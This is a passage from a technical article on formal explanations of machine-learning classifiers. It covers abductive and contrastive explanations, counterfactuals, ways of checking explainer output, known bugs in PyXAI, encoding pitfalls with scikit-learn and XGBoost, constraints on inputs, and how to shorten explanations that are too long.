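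Start from any list of CXps with two features each, and let N be the unknown number of AXps. Counting the minimal hitting sets of such a list is known to be #P-complete. Now add a new feature z and, for every old feature i, a new CXp {z, i}. An AXp that contains z consists of z and one of the N old AXps. An AXp without z has to contain every old feature, so there is only one. The score of z is therefore

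N / (N + 1),

and anyone who could compute this score quickly could also read off N.

In practice, a program computes the scores from the AXps it has found when time runs out. After the first round of the loan trace, the only known AXp is {1,3}, so the guarantor scores 1 and the home 0. Two rounds later, both have their correct score of 1/2. The AXps found first are not a random sample, so a partial list gives no bound on the error. Even before the search ends, though, a feature that has appeared in any AXp or CXp is certain to have a score above zero, and a feature that forms a CXp on its own is certain to have a score of exactly 1.

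### How a CXp differs from a counterfactual

A rejected applicant usually wants to know what to change. A CXp identifies which features to change, but not always what their new values should be. For example, the applicant (1,0,0,1) has a steady income and is a long-standing customer, but has neither a home nor a guarantor. The CXps of the rejection are {2} and {3}. The CXp {2} means that some change to home ownership leads to approval if everything else stays the same. The new value is obvious for a yes/no feature, but if the feature is the amount of income, the CXp doesn't specify how much would be enough.

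A counterfactual input such as (1,1,0,1) gives the new values, but it guarantees approval only for that exact input and doesn't show the applicant which of the other features matter. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) compares two ways to provide more information.

The first follows the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. In their account, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in all the closest possible worlds in which A is true. For a classifier, the closest worlds are the inputs of another class that differ from the original input in the fewest features. For the rejected applicant, these are (1,1,0,1) and (1,0,1,1), so the explanation is x₂ ∨ x₃, meaning that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had had a home or a guarantor. Such an explanation covers only the smallest CXps. For the approved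 applicant (1,1,1,1), the single closest rejected input is (0,1,1,1), and the explanation leaves out the CXp {2,3} because it takes two changes.

The second is called a conjunctive counterfactual explanation. It has three parts: a set of features to change, an input y that gives their new values, and a set of features that must keep their old values. Any input that meets these conditions gets the new class, whatever its other features are. For the rejected applicant, one such explanation is to acquire a home and keep the steady income. The bank then approves the loan whether or not the applicant has a guarantor or is a long-time customer.

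The sets of features to change are exactly the CXps, so existing algorithms can do most of the work:

1. Find a CXp Y of the instance v, together with an input y that differs from v on exactly the features in Y and gets another class.
2. Find an AXp of y. It always contains all of Y.
3. The remaining features of this AXp are the ones that must keep their old values.

Step 2 relies on the minimality of Y, which guarantees that every AXp of y contains all of Y. If an AXp left out a feature in Y, changing that feature back to its value in v would not affect the new class, so a proper subset of Y would already be enough to change the prediction. The search for the AXp therefore only has to test the features outside Y. In the example, Y = {2} and y = (1,1,0,1). The search keeps feature 1 and drops features 3 and 4, which gives the AXp {1,2}, so feature 1 has to keep its old value.

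Ignatiev and colleagues tested both kinds of explanation on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets. For boosted trees, computing a conjunctive explanation took 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 0.8 for a CXp and 1.5 for an AXp. The conjunctive explanations changed about two features and held eight others fixed, which left 58 percent of the features free. Listing all the closest worlds hit the five-minute limit for 428 predictions. The completed lists had a median of 19 entries, and the longest had 17,697.

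The guarantee was weaker for neural networks with two small hidden layers. Their explanations fixed about 21 features, and in 22 percent of cases they fixed every feature and so covered only y. Choosing a y on which the new class wins by a larger margin lowered that figure to 12 percent and took 4 milliseconds on average.

The next table gives averages for the conjunctive explanations and for three programs that search for a single altered input.

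| Method | Boosted trees: features changed | Boosted trees: seconds | Networks: features changed | Networks: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive explanation | 1.97 | 2.10 | 2.06 | 0.31 |
| DiCE | 2.31 | 0.48 | 2.08 | 0.41 |
| Growing Spheres | 3.51 | 5.52 | 9.84 | 27.55 |
| Wachter's method | 20.59 | 41.13 | 20.12 | 4.16 |

DiCE changed nearly as few features as the contrastive explanations (CXps), and on boosted trees it was four times as fast. It changed fewer features than the CXp in 13 percent of cases for boosted trees and 20 percent for networks. This is possible because the CXps were subset-minimal but not necessarily the smallest. Wachter's method does badly in this comparison partly because it is designed to limit the total size of the changes, not the number of features changed.

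Computing an AXp for the altered input that DiCE returns would extend its guarantee in the same way. But for boosted trees, 23 percent of these AXps left out at least one feature that DiCE had changed. Those changes were unnecessary, because the new class would have stayed the same without them.

The number of changed features is a crude measure of effort. A CXp that contains only income may require the applicant to earn three times as much, while a CXp with two features may require only two small adjustments. The algorithm for conjunctive explanations can partly account for this by choosing the y with the smallest changes among those that alter only the features in Y. It can't correct a poor choice of Y, so an applicant who would prefer two small changes needs to see more than one CXp.

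## Checking an explanation and the program that produced it

A mistake in an encoding or a solver setting can make an explanation wrong without causing an error message. Checking a finished explanation usually takes fewer tests than finding it, and running the deployed classifier can directly confirm many of the test results.

### The acceptance check

Suppose a program returns a set X of k features as an AXp of the instance (v, c). The checker first runs the deployed classifier on v and confirms that the class is c. It then makes k + 1 sufficiency tests:

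1. With X held, the test must prove that no counterexample exists.
2. For each feature i in X, with X∖{i} held, the test must return a counterexample.

The checker confirms that each counterexample lies in the feature space and agrees with v on the held features, then runs it through the deployed classifier. If the classifier still predicts c, the encoding or the solver has an error.

Checking a CXp Y of p features requires the opposite answers from checking an AXp. One test fixes the features in F∖Y and must return a counterexample, which the deployed classifier must place in another class. Then, for each feature i in Y, a test fixes i as well as F∖Y and must prove that no counterexample exists.

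The table shows both checks for the approved loan applicant (1,1,1,1).

| Candidate | Held at 1 | Required answer | Rejected input | What confirms the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXp {1,3} | {1,3} | no counterexample | none | solver |
| AXp {1,3} | {3} | a counterexample | (0,1,1,1) | classifier |
| AXp {1,3} | {1} | a counterexample | (1,0,0,1) | classifier |
| CXp {2,3} | {1,4} | a counterexample | (1,0,0,1) | classifier |
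| CXp {2,3} | {1,2,4} | no counterexample | none | solver |
| CXp {2,3} | {1,3,4} | no counterexample | none | solver |

For an AXp, only the first test needs a trusted solver. This test matters most because it establishes that the features force the class, and it is the only solver call the checker has to make if the original search saved its counterexamples. For a CXp, a single prediction proves that changing the features can change the class, so the most a faulty solver can do is leave unnecessary features in the set.

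Marques-Silva noted in 2024 that certifying a solver's answers has long been a hallmark of automated reasoning. Many SAT solvers can produce a proof that a formula has no solution, and a much simpler program can check that proof. But the proof concerns only the formula, so an explanation can be false despite a valid proof if the formula describes the classifier wrongly.

A checker should therefore use an encoding that someone wrote independently of the explainer. It can also draw random inputs that agree with v on X and run them through the deployed classifier. A single input that gets a different class refutes the explanation, but finding none among thousands doesn't prove it. For very small models, the checker doesn't need a solver. A forest that uses three thresholds on each of four features divides the feature space into 4⁴ = 256 regions, and one prediction per region covers every possible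 input. Small forests like this are useful for testing an explainer before relying on it for larger ones.

### Wrong answers from PyXAI

*PyXAI*, by Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, presents a Python library that explains decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. In *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*, Huang, Izza and colleagues (2025) tested the library's explanations of forests and boosted trees against the definitions of AXps and CXps. They separately counted sets that lack even the weak property and sets that have it but contain unnecessary features. They found incorrect explanations on most of the datasets they examined.

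PyXAI's developers replied on their website, in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, and confirmed one bug. In forests with two classes, the program applied the wrong rule when the trees' votes were tied, so some of its explanations did not force the prediction. The developers fixed this in version 1.1.1. They describe such cases as infrequent and expect them to be even rarer in forests with more trees.

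The redundant explanations were much more numerous, and the developers attribute them to a difference in definitions. PyXAI looks for minimal sets of the conditions that occur in the trees, such as "age above 5", whereas the study looked for minimal sets of features. Their example is a model that predicts the positive class when

(A > 5 ∧ A ≤ 30) ∨ (A > 5 ∧ B = 0),

where A is a patient's age and B = 1 means that the patient has had a certain vaccine. For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, fixing the age is enough, so the only AXp is {A}. In terms of conditions there are two minimal explanations: A > 5 with A ≤ 30, and A > 5 with B = 0. The second uses both features, so the study's test counts it as redundant.

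The developers argue that conditions can reveal more about the model than exact values. If the model decides who may receive a medication, a doctor might see nothing wrong with the explanation that the patient is 25, but the condition A > 5, where A is the patient's age, shows that the model would also approve the medication for a six-year-old.

This is a good defence of the redundant sets, but not of a set that fails to force the class. Fixing a feature at its value determines whether each condition on that feature holds, so if some conditions force the class, the features they mention force it too. A set of features that fails the sufficiency test is therefore wrong under both definitions.

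A contrastive explanation may also require an impossible change. Suppose the trees contain the conditions "income above 20" and "income above 30", and the applicant earns 40. A solver that treats the two conditions as unrelated may propose making the first false and leaving the second true, which is impossible for any income. PyXAI can add a "domain theory" that links such conditions. According to the developers, when the library uses this theory, it does not return the two wrong contrastive explanations shown in the study. In one case, the study reports a condition on feature 1, while the library with the theory returns a condition on feature 7. A user who leaves the theory out gets no warning, but the acceptance check would catch the mistake because no input would confirm the CXp.

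### Explainers with machine-checked proofs

Marques-Silva wrote in 2026 that formal guarantees matter only if researchers can validate the programs that provide them. Testing finds bugs but can't show that none remain, which a proof of the program's correctness can do if its assumptions hold.

In *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, Hurault and Marques-Silva used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove the algorithms for monotonic classifiers correct. They then extracted executable code from the proofs, used it to compute explanations, and report that it scales well in their experiments.

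The proofs also cover a larger family, called stable classifiers. The algorithm compares the predictions for two extreme inputs, and it is correct whenever two extremes with the same class guarantee that class for every input between them. A classifier can meet this condition without being monotonic. For example, renumbering the classes of a monotonic classifier usually destroys the monotonic order but does not affect the comparison.

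Monotonic classifiers are an easy case because the sufficiency test needs neither a solver nor an encoding. For a random forest, the proof would also have to show that the clauses correctly encode the trees and their vote, and the program would need a verified way to check the solver's answers. In 2024, Marques-Silva still described certification beyond monotonic classifiers as future research. rozlynd is attempting such certification for random forests in Coq, in an unfinished GitHub project called *Formally Certified Random Forest Explainer*.

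Certified code can still give wrong explanations if the classifier does not meet the assumptions of the proof, for instance if it looks monotonic but isn't. Other methods also have preconditions that are easy to miss. One method for decision trees rewrites each tree as the shortest possible DNF formula, and researchers have used it both to compute explanations and to check whether two trees always make the same prediction. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) shows that the equivalence check can be wrong unless two constraints hold, one of which may be difficult to guarantee.

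### When the encoding and the model disagree

Most encoding errors show up as a difference between the encoding and the deployed model on a single input. The encoding might allow another class even with every feature held at v, or the deployed model might give class c to a supposed counterexample. A developer can look for these differences by fixing the encoding's features to the values of each of a few thousand real and random inputs and comparing its predictions with the model's. Comparing the scores as well reveals errors that are too small to change the class on those inputs.

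One common error is to encode a forest from scikit-learn as a majority vote. Suppose three trees give an applicant approval probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. Two trees favour rejection, so a majority vote rejects the applicant. But scikit-learn averages the probabilities, and the average is 0.57, so the forest approves the applicant. The error is easy to overlook because the two rules agree on most inputs when most trees are confident.

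A change in a machine-learning library can also make a correct explainer wrong. XGBoost adds a constant, the base score, to the output of its trees. Newer versions store it differently, and according to PyXAI's *Release Notes*, PyXAI gave wrong predictions and explanations with XGBoost versions after 1.7.3 until PyXAI 2.0.0 fixed this. With two classes, the program must convert the base score p to ln(p / (1 − p)) before adding it. A base score of 0.3 becomes about −0.85, so if the trees add up to 0.5, the correct total is about −0.35, which gives the negative class. A program that omits the base score gets 0.5 and the positive class. A test on a model with p = 0.5 would not reveal the omission, because the converted constant is 0.

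Some users have to rewrite an explainer to keep up with such changes. *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy* (2026) describes a model that predicts sudden death in patients with a heart disease caused by a parasite. XReason, an explainer for XGBoost, relied on outdated software, so the researchers built a replacement with the SMT solver Z3 and XGBoost 2.1.4. They used it to explain the model's predictions for all 120 samples in their dataset.

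An encoder that rounds numbers differently from the model can send an input down the wrong branch. XGBoost stores features and thresholds as 32-bit numbers, and in that format 0.1 becomes about 0.1000000015. If a tree tests whether x < 0.1 and the input is 0.1, XGBoost compares two equal numbers and takes the "no" branch. An encoder that keeps the input in the more precise 64-bit format compares it with a slightly larger threshold and takes the "yes" branch. The encoder therefore has to round inputs and thresholds exactly as the model does.

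Adding scores causes a different rounding problem. A solver may add them exactly, while the deployed model rounds after each addition, so the two can disagree when two classes have nearly equal scores. Integer-programming solvers also accept constraints that hold only within a small tolerance. In either case, the solver may report a counterexample on which the two scores differ by perhaps a millionth and the deployed model still returns c.

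A safety margin solves this. The test counts an input as a counterexample if another class's score comes within δ of the predicted class's score, where δ is larger than the total possible error. If the test finds no such input, the fixed features guarantee the predicted class in the deployed model too. However, the explanation may include a feature it doesn't need, because the test also counts inputs that only nearly change the class.

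Exact ties can occur even without rounding. For example, a forest of four trees might reject an applicant when the vote is 2 to 2. If the encoding counts a tie as an approval, it will accept any set of features that guarantees two approving votes, although approval requires three. Random testing may rarely produce a tie, so it is better to use the solver to find an input on which two classes tie and compare the encoding with the deployed model on that input.

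Many programs use one-hot encoding, which represents a category by several yes/no columns, exactly one of which equals 1. With the columns "employed", "self-employed" and "retired", an employed applicant has the values (1,0,0). If the explainer treats the columns as independent features, it may report an impossible counterexample such as (1,1,0), in which the applicant is both employed and self-employed. It may also keep columns in the explanation that are needed only to rule out such impossible applicants.

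Requiring exactly one column to be 1 excludes such inputs but leaves a second problem. If deletion tries the first column first, it can drop that column, because zeros in the other two already imply that the applicant is employed. The explanation then lists two columns, "not self-employed" and "not retired", to express one fact. The explainer should therefore fix or free all three columns together. A CXp with only one column from the group is a clear sign that the columns are being handled incorrectly, since changing the category always changes two of them.

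A program that records only whether the solver found a counterexample will wrongly treat a timeout as proof that none exists. In a search for an AXp, the program then drops a feature that may be necessary, and the result may not force the class. After a timeout, the program should keep the feature. In a search for a CXp, it should likewise drop a feature only if it has an input that justifies the removal.

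Timeouts can also distort published comparisons. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* compares its explainer with PyXAI on random forests, but it averages each program's results over only the instances that program completed, which may differ between the two. A program that fails on difficult instances can appear to produce shorter or fewer explanations than one that completes them.

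### Impossible inputs

The definitions so far require an AXp to hold for every combination of feature values. If some combinations can't occur, a constraint C can exclude them. A set X is then a weak AXp if

∀x ∈ D: ( C(x) ∧ [ xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ X ] ) → κ(x) = c.

The definition of a weak CXp changes in the same way, so that only a possible input counts as a counterexample. Both properties are still monotone, and the deletion algorithm and the acceptance check work as before.

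Suppose that in the loan example everyone who owns a home has a steady income. The program adds this constraint to the hard part of the formula as the clause ¬x₂ ∨ x₁. To test {2}, the solver assumes x₂. The new clause requires x₁ to be true, while the rejection clause ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ requires it to be false. These requirements conflict, so home ownership is sufficient on its own.

| | AXps | CXps |
|---|---|---|
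| Without the constraint | {1,2}, {1,3} | {1}, {2,3} |
| With the constraint | {2}, {1,3} | {1,2}, {2,3} |

The constraint shortens one AXp and lengthens one CXp. Losing the steady income is no longer a CXp by itself, because the constraint rules out an applicant who owns a home but has no steady income. In general, excluding inputs can only remove counterexamples, so a weak AXp stays a weak AXp and may become reducible, while a weak CXp may need to change more features.

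Constraints can come from experts or from data. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) extract them from data in *Eliminating the Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*. But a rule that held for every past applicant may fail for the next one. If someone with a home but no steady income applies, the bank rejects the application even though {2} was supposed to guarantee approval. A bank that uses constraints should check each new applicant against them and treat a violation as a sign that earlier explanations may not apply.

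Constraints can also produce misleading AXps. Suppose also that only home owners are long-standing customers. Then {4} is an AXp even though the bank's rule ignores feature 4, because every long-standing customer owns a home and therefore has a steady income, which together ensure approval. In their work on explanations under constraints, Cooper and Amgoud address this problem by comparing coverage, the set of possible inputs to which an explanation applies. They would discard {4} because {2} covers every applicant that {4} covers. Without constraints, this comparison is unnecessary, because an explanation covers strictly more than another only if it fixes a proper subset of the other's features.

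For forests and neural networks, constraints do not put the sufficiency test in a harder complexity class, as long as it is quick to check whether an input satisfies them. They may even speed up the solver. But constraints can make an easy test hard, even for a decision tree with a single node that returns the value of x₀. Given any list of clauses over other features, adding x₀ to each clause produces a constraint that an input satisfies if x₀ = 1 or if it satisfies all the original clauses. For an instance with x₀ = 1, fixing no features guarantees class 1 exactly when the original clauses have no solution. This test is therefore coNP-complete under arbitrary constraints. It remains fast for decision trees if the constraints are Horn clauses.

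The two-prediction test for monotonic classifiers is also no longer exact. With only x₂ held, the lower extreme in the loan example is (0,1,0,0). The bank would reject this applicant, so the test classifies {2} as not sufficient, even though the constraint makes this applicant impossible. Comparing coverage takes even more computation, because each comparison of two sets requires another check over all possible inputs, and there may be exponentially many sets to compare.

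### When a correct explanation is too long

An explanation can pass every check and still be of little use to a person. For the karhunen data, the random forest's AXps contained an average of 35 of the 64 features. Those features are coefficients computed from images of digits, so most readers would learn little even from an AXp with five features.

Explanations are often long, but in the study of heart patients, every logic-based explanation had fewer than ten features. The karhunen figure refers to subset-minimal AXps, so shorter ones may exist. Searching for the smallest AXp could find them without weakening the guarantee, but it takes longer and might shorten the explanation very little. If there are many CXps and no two share a feature, every AXp is long, and a short list of important features would omit something the prediction depends on.

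When every AXp is long, a CXp may be more useful. On the karhunen data, CXps averaged less than a third the length of AXps. But a CXp only shows how the class could change and guarantees nothing about other inputs.

Other ways to shorten an AXp give up part of the guarantee. Constraints exclude some inputs from it, and a distance limit restricts it to inputs near the instance. Probabilistic explanations allow exceptions, although Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva consider computing such explanations exactly to be unrealistic in most cases. A reader has to know which of these limits applies, since a list of five features looks the same whether the guarantee is full or covers only changes of up to 5 percent.

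Grouping related features keeps the full guarantee and reduces the number of tests. A bank could treat all the details about an applicant's income as one item, which the algorithm holds fixed or frees as a whole. However, the explanation then doesn't show which details in a group matter, and a single necessary detail keeps the entire group in the explanation.

An inflated explanation keeps every entry in the list but makes each one more informative by replacing a fixed value with a range. For the patient aged 25, "age 25" becomes "age above 5 and at most 30". This also gives the doctor the information that PyXAI's developers wanted to provide. A program can start from an AXp, widen one range at a time, and use the sufficiency test to check that the class is still certain. The result depends on the order in which the ranges are widened, much as the result of deletion depends on the order of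 removal. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (2025) instead searches for the most general explanation, using hitting sets to propose candidates and a solver to test them. This gives a single explanation that doesn't depend on an arbitrary order, but it requires solving an optimisation problem that is much harder than a short series of tests.
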